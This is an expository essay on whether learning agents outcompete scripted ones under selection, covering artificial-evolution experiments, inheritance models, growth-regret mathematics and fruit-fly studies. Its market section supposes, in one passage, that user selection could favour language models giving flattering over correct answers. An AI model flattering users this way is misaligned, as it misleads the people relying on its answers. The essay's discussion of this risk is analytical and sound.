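# Learning and scripted agents under selection: evidence from artificial evolution and its meaning for AI safety

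## What is evolving, what is learning, and who decides what counts as success

Artificial evolution is a family of methods in which a computer copies programs, alters some of the copies, and keeps or discards them according to how well they do. Engineers use it to search for designs. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike processes in software and other media, use it to study evolution in a setting where they can rerun it. The programs are often agents, meaning they take in information about their surroundings and act on it. Some agents follow the same rules from start to finish, while others learn as they go.

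When learning and scripted agents share a population, we can ask whether the learners leave more copies than the scripted agents, and under what conditions. We can also ask what selection favors, since the population fills up with whatever leaves copies, and this may not be what the people who set it up intended. Both answers depend on what passes from parent to offspring, and on who or what decides which agents have offspring.

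### Evolution without biology

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness, an individual's contribution to later generations, is heritable, so parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do too. Lewontin wrote that a population will change while these principles hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) finds the same core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness in most later versions of the argument.

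Selection does not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that offspring could just as well resemble their parents because of culture. Selection can also happen when nothing is scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster.

Programs can meet these conditions easily. In *Genetic Programming and Co-Evolution with Exogenous Fitness in an Artificial Life Environment*, Waters and Sheppard (1999) used a computer game called AI Wars, in which virtual "bugs" fight each other. Players normally write each bug's program by hand, but Waters and Sheppard filled two species with random valid programs and let them fight, up to ten bugs to a battle. The game scored each bug for damage done and damage avoided, and bugs with higher scores were more likely to become parents. Parents swapped stretches of code to make offspring, and every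 line of a new bug had a 10 per cent chance of mutation. In each generation, four new bugs replaced the four weakest members of their species. The code therefore varied, offspring inherited it, and some bugs fought more successfully than others. Early bugs often killed themselves, for instance by firing missiles with their own shields up, while later generations lowered the shields first. Waters and Sheppard called their results preliminary (their third run had reached generation 143, with 20 bugs per species), but self-destructive behaviour disappeared in all three runs.

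Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that change without meeting them, such as one whose variants have equal numbers of offspring but reproduce at different speeds. It also describes populations that meet the conditions but do not change, because selection keeps several variants in balance. Reproductive speed matters for software, where one program may copy itself many times while another is still finishing a task, so counting offspring per parent is not enough without also specifying a period of time.

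### Scripts, frozen agents and learners

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates two ways in which the average behaviour of a population can shift. A lineage, meaning an agent and all its descendants, can grow as a share of the population, or it can change what it does. In the bug experiment, all the change came through copying and mutation between battles. Each program stayed the same during a battle, so no bug learned anything.

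A bug that a player writes by hand is a scripted agent, and experience does not change its behaviour. A bug from generation 143 is a frozen trained agent. Selection produced its behaviour, but in the arena it follows its code as rigidly as the player's bug does. A learning agent keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience while it is being judged.

In a learning agent, the rule that connects situations to actions changes. One of the randomly generated bugs contained a line that made it scan ahead whenever it ran out of ammunition. Its behavior varied with its circumstances, but it wasn't learning, because the rule stayed the same.

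People sometimes summarise the evidence as "adaptive beats rigid", which covers three different claims. When a frozen trained agent beats a scripted one, neither adapts during the contest, so the result only compares behaviour found by searching through many candidates with behaviour chosen by a programmer. When a learning agent beats a scripted one, the cause is unclear, because the learner may have started with better behaviour or the script may have been bad. Only comparing a learning agent with a frozen copy of itself isolates the value of continued learning. The learner can do worse if the environment has not changed since training, because most of its experiments make its behaviour worse, but it can do better when the environment has changed and the frozen copy's behaviour is out of date.

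### What the offspring gets

When agents learn, it matters whether their offspring inherit what they learned. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, built a simple simulation in which each agent carries a string of ten bits and the environment is another ten-bit string, usually all ones. The share of matching bits sets the agent's income, so six matches bring in 0.6 units of resources per time step. When an agent reaches ten units, it copies itself and splits its resources equally with the copy, which replaces a random member of the population.

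Agents that can learn carry a second string of ten bits. The proportion of ones in it sets their "curiosity", or how often they run trials. In each trial, the agent flips one bit at random and flips it back if income falls. Each trial uses up 0.1 units.

Take an agent born with six bits right, and follow it and its offspring under each kind of inheritance.

Under Darwinian inheritance, the agent never learns. It has six bits right when it copies itself, and its offspring also starts with six unless copying errors change that. These errors occur at a rate of 1 per cent and are the only source of new behaviour.

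Under Baldwinian inheritance, the agent learns but does not pass on what it learned. Suppose an agent that starts with six correct bits uses trials to correct two more before it copies itself. It now earns at the rate of an agent with eight correct bits, minus what the trials use up, so it reproduces sooner. Its offspring still starts with six and has to find the other two for itself. The simulated world of Ackley and Littman (1992) worked along these lines, with evolution setting the starting weights of neural networks and learning adjusting them during life.

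Under Lamarckian inheritance, the offspring starts with all eight. Thomsen and Rasmussen passed on the learned string without copying errors, so new behaviour in their Lamarckian populations comes only from learning.

The table follows the offspring under the simulation's standard costs, with curiosity set to one half for the agents that learn. The last column assumes that the offspring discovers nothing new before it copies itself.

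| Inheritance | Parent's correct bits, at birth and when copying | Offspring's correct bits at birth | Offspring's income per step, after trial costs | Steps until the offspring copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 6, then 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 8.3 |
| Baldwinian | 6, then 8 | 6 | 0.55 | 9.1 |
| Lamarckian | 6, then 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 6.7 |

The Baldwinian offspring is worst off at the start, because it has to search for things its parent already knew. The philosopher Samir Okasha's criticism of Lewontin, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies here. Okasha's point is that the parents who reproduce most must also be the ones whose offspring carry the trait. It isn't enough that the trait helps parents reproduce and that offspring tend to resemble their parents. A Baldwinian agent that got ahead through a lucky discovery leaves more offspring, but they don't inherit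 the discovery.

Learning can steer evolution even when what is learned is not inherited. If every agent can easily learn its last few correct bits, being born with eight correct instead of seven gives less of an advantage, and being born a fast learner gives more. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who argued in 1896 that selection would preserve the most adaptable individuals and that biology therefore did not need Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits. The effect concerns which inborn traits spread, whereas "Baldwinian inheritance" describes only what passes to offspring and can occur with little of the effect.

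An agent's kind can also change. A trial in this simulation can flip a bit in the curiosity string, and Lamarckian offspring inherit the result. In a constant environment, once most bits were right, most trials did harm. Learners won out in Thomsen and Rasmussen's Lamarckian population, but it ended up consisting entirely of agents with high income and no curiosity, which no longer learned.

### A language model with fixed weights and a memory

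A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if a company never changes the weights after deployment, the model may not act like a frozen trained agent, because it can still respond to corrections. When a user corrects a mistake early in a conversation, the correction stays in the model's context, the text it takes as input, and may keep it from repeating the mistake. If the system also has a memory, a store of notes that it loads into later conversations, the correction may last for months.

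Whether a language model is a learning agent or a frozen one depends on what counts as part of the agent and how long it is judged. The weights alone turn one text into another in a fixed way, so the improved answer is just a response to a different input, like the bug that scans when it has no ammunition. If the agent includes both the weights and the context, and is judged over a long conversation, it is a learning agent because it changes its behaviour from experience during that time. The same system is frozen when it is judged on single questions, each in a fresh conversation with no memory.

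Questions about selection are usually better asked of the whole running system than of the weights alone, because users and testers keep or drop the whole system. To test whether that system learns, an experimenter can run it twice through the same series of tasks, wiping the context and notes after every task in one of the runs. If the two runs differ in the later tasks, something in the unwiped system was learning.

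The company's choices about what to copy determine the kind of inheritance. A second copy with the same weights and blank notes gives Baldwinian inheritance, because only the first copy benefits from its experience. If the company copies the notes too, the inheritance is Lamarckian. It could also train its next model on records of the old one's conversations, which would pass on only some of what the old one had learned. Lo and Zhao describe such partial transfer with a single number that combines how much an agent can change within a generation with how faithfully the change reaches the next. In their comparison of biology with AI systems, the counterpart of inherited behaviour is an inherited model or agent "configuration", which seems broad enough to include a file of notes. The term also covers systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code and pass on the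 successful changes.

Different parts of one system may follow different rules. In Thomsen and Rasmussen's example, a self-driving car's physical parts evolve in a Darwinian way, since nobody can update an engine that is already on the road, while its software evolves in a Lamarckian way. Weights and notes differ in a similar way.

The notes might even evolve on their own. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) distinguishes an agent from a replicator, the thing that multiplies, which in biology is the gene and not the animal. If people pass a useful set of instructions from one model to another, the instructions have their own lineage and can spread even as the models that carry them are replaced. Counting models would not measure that spread.

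### Scores, survival and the ground between

In biology, fitness is a matter of descendants. In engineering the word usually names a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a fitness function as an automated criterion that reflects the researcher's goal, for example how far a simulated robot walks before it falls. When a score that people wrote decides which agents the computer copies, fitness is designer-set. (The literature also calls it explicit or exogenous.)

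Survival-set fitness, also called implicit or endogenous fitness, has no such score. The classic case is Tierra, a simulated world by the ecologist Thomas Ray. As *Models of Extinction* describes it, Tierra began with one "ancestor" program that only copied itself into a new part of the computer's memory, with occasional errors. Programs that copied themselves well became common. Some later programs were parasites that stole other programs' resources to reproduce, and some helped one another copy. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) reprints a passage in which Ray says that selection by a simulator's own criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection".

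Papers do not use the labels "endogenous" and "exogenous" consistently. Waters and Sheppard called the game's built-in score endogenous and the extra rewards they added, when that score failed to produce the bugs they wanted, exogenous. People wrote both the score and the rewards, and both determined which bugs had offspring, so both are designer-set in the sense used here.

Many systems lie in between. Even in a world of self-copying programs, the programmer has to fix some part of how reproduction works, an objection that *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* credits to Thomas Miconi. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) treats this as a matter of degree. Evaluation, reproduction and variation can each arise from the agents' own workings or from machinery that the programmer added, and every existing artificial system relies on at least some added machinery.

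The ten-bit agents are not scored or ranked. Each one copies itself when it has gathered enough, but the amount it gathers is exactly proportional to its match with a string the experimenters chose. The experimenters therefore set the target just as much as if they had scored the agents.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) goes much further towards using survival as the measure of success. Its creatures, called Ents, live in a simulated landscape with a light source and plants that grow by it. They eat, age, starve and breed, and every action uses energy. The program contains no score for success, but Bailey did set the rules for energy use. For example, the energy an idle body uses rises with its mass to the power of two thirds. Such rules help some ways of life succeed and make others fail without naming any of them as the goal. A designer who sets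 them influences the outcome but can easily be wrong about what it will be.

Ents also learn from rewards, which are signals that strengthen particular behaviours. A reward shapes what an agent does during its life, but its fitness depends on whether it survives and breeds. Bailey's Ents inherit the strengths of their rewards from their mother, who first revises them based on her own experience. An Ent that finds the wrong things rewarding will pursue them and leave fewer offspring. Abrantes and colleagues tried to make reward match fitness by using a reward built to track the survival and copying of an agent's genes. They admit that this is only possible in a simulation, where someone outside can supply the reward.

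A market is harder to classify. When several companies offer language models and users choose among them, nobody writes down a score. A popular model runs in more copies, and a company may withdraw an unpopular one, so users act as the environment in determining how many copies run, much as light and food do for the Ents. But the company decides which model the next one is built from, and it can weigh sales against running costs, test results or safety. If it also collects users' ratings and trains on them, the ratings become a designer-set score, because someone chose which reactions to count. A single product can therefore be subject to both kinds of fitness at different times.

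Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that evolution does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that whether they become so depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe the two usual scenarios: breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control the copying, and ecosystem scenarios, in which open competition does the selecting. A market fits neither neatly, because users supply much of the selection pressure while companies control reproduction. Users can also select only on what they notice, so if they cannot tell a flattering answer from a correct one, their choices will favour whichever is more pleasant.

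### Evolution that does not settle down

The ten-bit agents cannot improve further once all ten bits are right. Artificial-life researchers have long wanted to know what a simulation needs to keep producing new kinds of behaviour or structure, as life on Earth has. They call this goal open-ended evolution.

An influential 2014 account by Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley lists four conditions that an evolving system must meet. Individuals must satisfy a minimal criterion before they reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of satisfying it, as plants did by making grazing possible. Individuals must themselves decide how to interact with the world. The way they are encoded must not limit how complex they can become. The list does not include learning within a lifetime, so a system whose agents act on fixed inherited rules could in principle meet all four.

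Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, look at a system's output instead of its machinery, and they do not require it to evolve at all. An observer watches a series of artifacts, which might be organisms, designs or strategies, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if, with the observer's knowledge held at any time $t$, there is always something harder to predict further on:

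$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always reduces the error:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. Random static on a television is learnable, but once the observer has worked out the odds of each pattern, nothing new is left. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the channels already seen don't help the observer predict the next one.

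Taken literally, the conditions have some odd consequences. A single artifact that taught the observer nothing would violate the learnability condition, while surprise that grew by ever smaller amounts and never exceeded some ceiling would satisfy the novelty condition. The conditions are probably more useful as a guide to what to measure than as a strict test.

The two accounts disagree about real systems. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020) treats endogenous fitness as the basis of open-ended digital evolution, which would make open-endedness unlikely in any system that runs on a designer's score. Yet Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as open-ended for human observers. It trained by playing against itself to win a game whose rules people invented, and it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that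 they could learn from. Hughes and colleagues add that AlphaGo was narrow, and that the fixed rules helped make the search manageable. Whether a designer's score rules out lasting novelty therefore depends partly on whether open-endedness means the kind of process Soros and Stanley describe or a stream of surprises that observers can learn from.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who is watching and for how long. Another example from Hughes and colleagues is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. They call it finitely open-ended because the novelty began to level off after about a month of training, limited by the variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. An observer who stopped watching after three weeks could not have known that the novelty would level off.

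## Mathematical models of when learning beats fixed behaviour

Learning helped the ten-bit agents only while they still had bits to correct. To work out how long the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks, we need a model simple enough to solve. Lo and Zhao use Brennan and Lo's 2011 model, in which each individual makes one choice in its life and the effect of learning appears in the growth of its lineage.

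### The growth model

Each individual chooses action $a$ or action $b$ before the environment enters state $\alpha$ or state $\beta$. For example, animals might nest on a hill or in a valley before a year that may be wet or dry. In state $\alpha$, everyone who chose $a$ has $m$ offspring and everyone who chose $b$ has none. In state $\beta$ it is the other way round. State $\alpha$ occurs with probability $p$, independently in each generation, and the whole population faces the same state.

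A single number, $f$, describes a lineage's behaviour: the probability that each member chooses $a$. In a large lineage a fraction $f$ of the members will do so, which means that the lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ after state $\alpha$ and $m(1-f)$ after state $\beta$. The lineage's growth rate is the average of the natural logarithms of these two factors, weighted by how often each state occurs:

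$$I_p(f)=\log m+p\log f+(1-p)\log(1-f).$$

The logarithm is used because growth factors multiply over time. A lineage that doubles and then halves returns to its original size. The logarithms of 2 and ½ add up to zero, which correctly represents no net growth, whereas the plain average of the two factors is 1.25, which would incorrectly mean the lineage had grown.

The growth rate is highest when $f=p$. If $p=0.6$ and the successful action brings two offspring, a lineage with $f=0.6$ grows by about 2 per cent a generation in the long run. With $f=0.5$ it stays the same size, because half its members have two offspring each in either state, and with $f=0.4$ it shrinks by about 6 per cent a generation. A lineage that always chooses $a$ has the most expected offspring, 1.2 per member against 1.04 for $f=0.6$, but it dies out the first time state $\beta$ occurs.

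Mixing is best only because all individuals share the same risk. If each individual faced an independently drawn state, a large lineage that always chose $a$ would average close to 1.2 offspring per member every generation and outgrow all the others.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from the optimum its growth regret:

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f)=p\,\bigl[\log p-\log f\bigr]+(1-p)\,\bigl[\log(1-p)-\log(1-f)\bigr].$$

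The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, here the environment's ($p$ and $1-p$) and the lineage's ($f$ and $1-f$). It does not depend on $m$ and is zero only when $f=p$. When $f$ is close to $p$, regret is roughly $(f-p)^2/[2p(1-p)]$, so halving the error reduces regret to about a quarter. With $p=0.6$, a lineage at $f=0.4$ loses 0.081 of log growth per generation, and one at $f=0.5$ loses 0.020.

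### Three ways to catch up after a change

Lo and Zhao then change the environment once, permanently, from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. A small fraction $q_0$ of the population already has the new optimal behaviour and keeps it throughout, while everyone else starts with the old behaviour. The average behaviour of the two lineages determines the regret of the whole population, and they ask how fast that regret falls. In their main example, $p$ moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and $q_0$ is 1 in 10,000.

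**Darwinian.** Both lineages keep their behaviour, so only their shares change. In the example, the odds of the right lineage against the wrong one rise by half after every state $\alpha$ (0.6 divided by 0.4) and fall by a third after every state $\beta$ (0.4 divided by 0.6), so one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ cancel out. Regret falls to 1 per cent of its starting value once there have been 29 more $\alpha$s than $\beta$s. On average this surplus grows by 0.2 a generation, so the expected wait is 145 generations, the same as in Lo and Zhao's 200,000 simulated histories.

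By their Theorem 1, regret shrinks at a long-run rate of $2\Delta$, where $\Delta=\mathcal{R}_{p_{\text{new}}}(p_{\text{old}})$ is the right lineage's growth advantage, here 0.081. The factor of two appears because regret is roughly the square of the error. The rate doesn't depend on how rare the right lineage was at the start, but making that lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations to the waiting time. If no individual has the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

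**Lamarckian.** The lineage that starts out wrong now learns, and its offspring inherit the result. Each generation closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap:

$$f_{t+1}=f_t+\lambda\,(p_{\text{new}}-f_t).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the gap falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 generations, and regret is then down to about 1 per cent. By Theorem 2, the long-run rate is $-2\log(1-\lambda)$, and the expected wait stays bounded however rare the right lineage is. Each individual acts once, before its learning can help it, so this mechanism would be no different from the Darwinian one if offspring did not inherit the learned behaviour.

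**Agent-directed.** Before the learning step, the agent generates $n$ variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, anywhere from nothing up to a maximum fraction $\rho$. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and the lineage learns from there as before. Theorem 3 adds a term for search to the Lamarckian rate:

$$-2\log(1-\lambda)+2G_n(\rho),\qquad G_n(\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log(1-\rho U^*)\right],$$

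where $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random draws between 0 and 1. Lo and Zhao set $\rho$ to 0.5 in the example, so that a variant can at best halve the gap. The table gives the average number of generations until regret has fallen to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Mechanism | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian, $\lambda=0.1$ | 11 | 22 | 33 |
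| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The fall from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that a variant always moves in the right direction, by a quarter of the gap on average. It isn't evidence for search, because with one variant the evaluator has nothing to choose between. A plain Lamarckian lineage with $\lambda$ at about 0.34 would have the same long-run rate.

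Choosing has an effect only with more variants, and the effect fades quickly when $\rho$ is below one, since no variant can close more than its maximum. If generating variants uses resources, there is a best number to generate. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, each variant uses a twentieth of the resources needed for a round of learning. Total resource use is lowest with nine variants when a variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close half and three when it can close a fifth. When a variant can close only half of one per cent, the agent does best not to search. An agent that minimises its resource use therefore searches less on harder problems.

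Theorem 4 ranks the three mechanisms: agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian slowest, provided that

$$\lambda>1-e^{-\Delta}.$$

This is the condition for $-2\log(1-\lambda)$ to exceed $2\Delta$. In the example, learning must close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation.

The condition concerns the very long run and can be misleading over shorter periods. A lineage with $\lambda=0.05$ fails it, yet by the same formulas it would cut regret to 1 per cent in about 45 generations, long before Darwinian selection does. The Darwinian population would overtake it only after about 300 generations, when regret is negligible in both. Darwinian selection reaches 1 per cent first only if learning is very slow, as at $\lambda=0.01$, where Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian population takes 223 generations.

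### Which agents the learners beat

These are times for a whole population to adapt, and it would be easy to read them as the score of a contest in which learners beat fixed agents. In that contest, the fixed lineage with the right behaviour never loses ground. Write $q_t$ for its share in generation $t$ and $\bar f_t$ for the population's average behaviour. Lo and Zhao's rule for updating the shares then implies

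$$\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1}\mid q_t]=q_t\left(1+\frac{(p_{\text{new}}-\bar f_t)^2}{\bar f_t\,(1-\bar f_t)}\right).$$

The fraction is never negative, so the expected share of the right script never falls. It rises only a little, because the learners soon behave almost as well as the script. In each generation, the logarithm of the script's odds increases, on average, by the learners' current regret. At $\lambda=0.1$, these increases total about 0.43 over all generations, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5. A script that began as one individual in 10,000 therefore ends up at around 1.5 in 10,000.

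Learners make up nearly the whole population at the end, as they did at the start. Learning let them keep their place, whereas in the Darwinian population selection had to replace the majority, which had the wrong script. Most of the difference between 145 generations and 22 arises because the right script was so rare at the start. If half the population had started with it, Darwinian selection would have needed about 40 generations to cut regret to 1 per cent of its starting level.

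The learner does beat a frozen copy of itself. If learners with $\lambda=0.1$ enter the changed world beside an equal number of agents that keep playing 0.4, they will typically outnumber those agents by about four to one after 22 generations, and their lead will keep growing by roughly 8 per cent a generation. So a learner beats an out-of-date script but slightly trails an up-to-date one. Any general case for learning therefore depends on how often scripts go out of date, and the world in Lo and Zhao's model changes only once.

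### A world that keeps changing

The next calculation extends Lo and Zhao's model and does not appear in their paper. Let $p$ alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 in phases of $L$ generations. No fixed behaviour is optimal in both phases. The best script plays 0.5 and loses 0.0201 per generation throughout. A script that plays 0.6 loses nothing in one phase and 0.081 per generation in the other, for a higher average loss of about 0.04.

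The learner spends each phase closing the gap and then sees it reopen. Once this has settled into a cycle, the gap at the start of each phase is

$$g=\frac{0.2}{1+(1-\lambda)^L},$$

and the learner's average loss per generation is

$$\frac1L\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\mathcal{R}_{0.6}\!\left(0.6-g(1-\lambda)^k\right).$$

The phases at 0.4 are a mirror image and give the same result. In the table, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the ability to learn also reduces the second learner's log growth by 0.01 per generation, which amounts to about 1 per cent fewer offspring.

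| Generations per phase | Loss of free learner | Loss of learner paying 0.01 | Loss of script at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0223 | 0.0323 | 0.0201 |
| 11 | 0.0201 | 0.0301 | 0.0201 |
| 20 | 0.0166 | 0.0266 | 0.0201 |
| 41 | 0.0101 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.0143 | 0.0201 |

In this model, learning with no fitness penalty matches the script when phases last about 11 generations. With a penalty of 0.01, phases must last about 41 generations. If the penalty exceeds 0.0201, roughly a 2 per cent reduction in offspring, learning never beats the script, however long the phases are, because the script's disadvantage before the penalty is never greater than that.

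When the environment changes very fast, the learner does only slightly worse than the script. It never gets far in either direction before $p$ flips, so it stays near 0.5, much as the script does. Even a free learner that jumped to the new optimum in one generation would be wrong for the first generation of every phase, and would need phases of at least five generations to do better than the script.

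A penalty for learning also matters at the other extreme, when the world stops changing. The right script then gains 0.01 on the penalised learner in every generation, and its lead grows without limit. Starting from one in 10,000, it would typically reach half the population after about 880 generations. Thomsen and Rasmussen's Lamarckian learners lost their curiosity for a similar reason.

The thresholds depend on the numbers chosen. A bigger swing in $p$, for example, makes any fixed compromise perform worse, which favours learning. But learning should generally beat fixed behaviour only when changes are large enough that a compromise performs badly, and far enough apart that the gains from learning exceed its losses before the next change.

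### How the learner knows which way to go

Even the costly learner in that calculation has an advantage that no real learner has. In every generation it moves towards $p_{\text{new}}$, although nobody has told it what $p_{\text{new}}$ is. Lo and Zhao are open about this. Their rule fixes the direction and speed of learning and leaves out how individuals learn, and their proofs require that the learner's path not depend on which states actually occur. A learner that works from experience breaks that condition, since the states are its experience. (If the learner has the wrong target altogether, learning faster only takes it there sooner, as Lo and Zhao also show.)

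One possible source of direction is the learner's own ancestry. Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021), in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, study agents that cannot observe the environment or talk to one another. Each agent inherits a strategy, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing among several types, and also a record of which types its ancestors chose. At regular intervals it updates the strategy:

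$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\eta\, j,$$

where $\pi$ is the strategy, $j$ is the frequency with which its ancestors chose each type since the last update, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. An agent, in other words, does more of what its ancestors did.

This works because of survivorship bias. Suppose everyone picks between two types by tossing a coin, and one type has two offspring while the other has one. Two thirds of the next generation will have a parent of the first type, even though only half the parents chose it. Agents that copy their ancestors' choices therefore shift towards what succeeded without needing to know why. Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that, on average, the update moves in the direction that raises the population's long-run growth. In their simulations, it reached the best strategy faster than random mutation.

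They also extend the statistician Ronald Fisher's classic result that selection raises average fitness in proportion to how much fitness varies across the population. In their version, the gain from learning depends on how much fitness varied among the ancestors, because there is nothing to learn from a family record in which all the types did equally well.

Nakashima and Kobayashi keep the probabilities of the environment's states constant. The following calculation, which again appears in neither paper, puts their learner in the alternating world. In Lo and Zhao's model everyone who chooses the wrong action dies childless, so all survivors had parents who chose the action that succeeded. If the agents update every generation, the lineage moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards "always $a$" after state $\alpha$, and towards "always $b$" after state $\beta$. These steps lead to the optimum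 on average, but each one overshoots, so the lineage keeps fluctuating around the optimum even when the probabilities haven't changed for a long time.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the jitter alone reduces log growth by about 0.03 per generation. The script at 0.5 loses only 0.02, so this learner never beats it, however long the phases last, even with no separate fitness penalty for learning. A slower learner jitters less but takes longer to catch up after each change. The best compromise is a rate of around 0.04. At that rate, the learner matches the script when phases last roughly 100 generations.

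The learner that always knew which way to go needed only a ninth of that time. Having to find out what works from a limited number of noisy outcomes is a separate disadvantage of learning, and in this example it is much larger than the 0.01 penalty applied earlier.

### Predictable within a life but not between lives

*On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises a 1991 argument by the biologist David Stephens that learning is useful for dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one. Selection can build in the right response if nothing changes between generations, and experience gives no guide to what comes next if nothing is regular within a lifetime.

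Suppose that one of two actions is better throughout an individual's life, and that the same action is better in a fraction $s$ of lifetimes. A scripted agent that always takes this action is right with probability $s$. A learner follows its early experience, which points to the better action with probability $r$, so it is right more often than the scripted agent when $r>s$. If $r$ is 0.8, the learner is right more often when the same action is better in 70 per cent of lifetimes, but less often when that figure is 90 per cent. Whether learning is better therefore depends on both how reliable experience is and how often the world changes.

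The learner also needs time to gain experience. Suppose it guesses on its first ten decisions and gets half of them right. With $r=0.8$ and $s=0.7$, it must make more than 30 decisions in total to outperform the script. In the simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, learning was also less likely to evolve when lives were short. Learning can also harm the body. In fruit flies, biologists have linked forming long-term memories to shorter lives and fewer eggs.

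Evidence from living animals came late. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, remarked that there were few hard facts about how learning evolves. For her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) bred fruit flies under controlled patterns of change. Her first experiment varied how reliable the flies' experience was (corresponding to $r$) and how fixed the best action was (corresponding to $s$). Over 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether the flies evolved to learn or not to learn.

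Her second experiment ran for 40 generations and varied whether smells or colours were the reliable cue. The flies evolved to learn better about whichever cue was reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, later developed a mathematical model of such differences and tested it, again on flies. The results suggest that selection shapes what an animal learns from as well as whether it learns, so even a learner inherits a good deal of scripted behaviour.

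Stephens's condition and the alternating world, where learning failed when the environment changed every generation, seem to conflict because learning helps at different times in the two models. Stephens's animals use what they learn within their own lives, so the environment must stay stable for one lifetime but can change completely before the next. Lo and Zhao's individuals act once and pass on a small improvement, so the lineage learns, and the environment must stay stable for many generations. When Lo and Zhao relate their model to AI, a generation corresponds to one cycle of improving a model or agent. A system that adapts within a single task is closer to Stephens's animals, while one that improves only from version to version needs conditions that last for several versions.

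Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) review the field in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*. They find broad agreement that the environment's predictability and rate of change help determine when learning evolves, but also that "change" means markedly different things in different models. A result that learning beats fixed behaviour "in changing environments" is therefore hard to apply without knowing what changed, how often, and how many decisions or generations the learner had before it changed again.

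## Simulated worlds where survival decides

Lo and Zhao's learners improved because the right direction was built into the model. An agent in a simulated world must judge from its senses alone whether things are getting better or worse, and if it gets this wrong, it starves or a predator catches it. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn anything useful when natural selection was the only feedback.

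### Two inherited networks

The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, predators, trees to hide in, and walls. According to Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, an agent's only action is to move to one of the four neighbouring squares. Where it moves determines whether it eats, hides or dies. The program contains no score, and an agent can reproduce once it has stored enough energy, either by copying its genome with mutations or by mixing it with that of a nearby agent.

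The genome describes two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes what the agent senses and outputs a number rating how good its situation is, and this network's weights stay fixed for the agent's life. The action network picks the next move. It starts from inherited weights, which learning then changes.

At every step, the agent evaluates its situation and compares the result with the previous step's. If the evaluation has risen, learning makes the last move more likely in similar situations, and if it has fallen, less likely. The updated action network then picks the next move. Offspring get the evaluation and action weights their parent was born with, so inheritance is Baldwinian.

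Suppose an agent steps towards a plant. If its evaluation network gives a higher number near food, the agent becomes more likely to approach plants. If the relevant weight has the opposite sign, the agent learns from the same step to avoid plants, and it starves even though its learning rule works correctly.

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that did only one of the two. They also ran controls with fixed random weights and with random movement. The measure was roughly the average time until a population died out. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution alone did far worse. Learning alone presumably did well, even though selection never improved those agents' goals, because some agents had useful goals by luck and could learn to act on them within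 one life.

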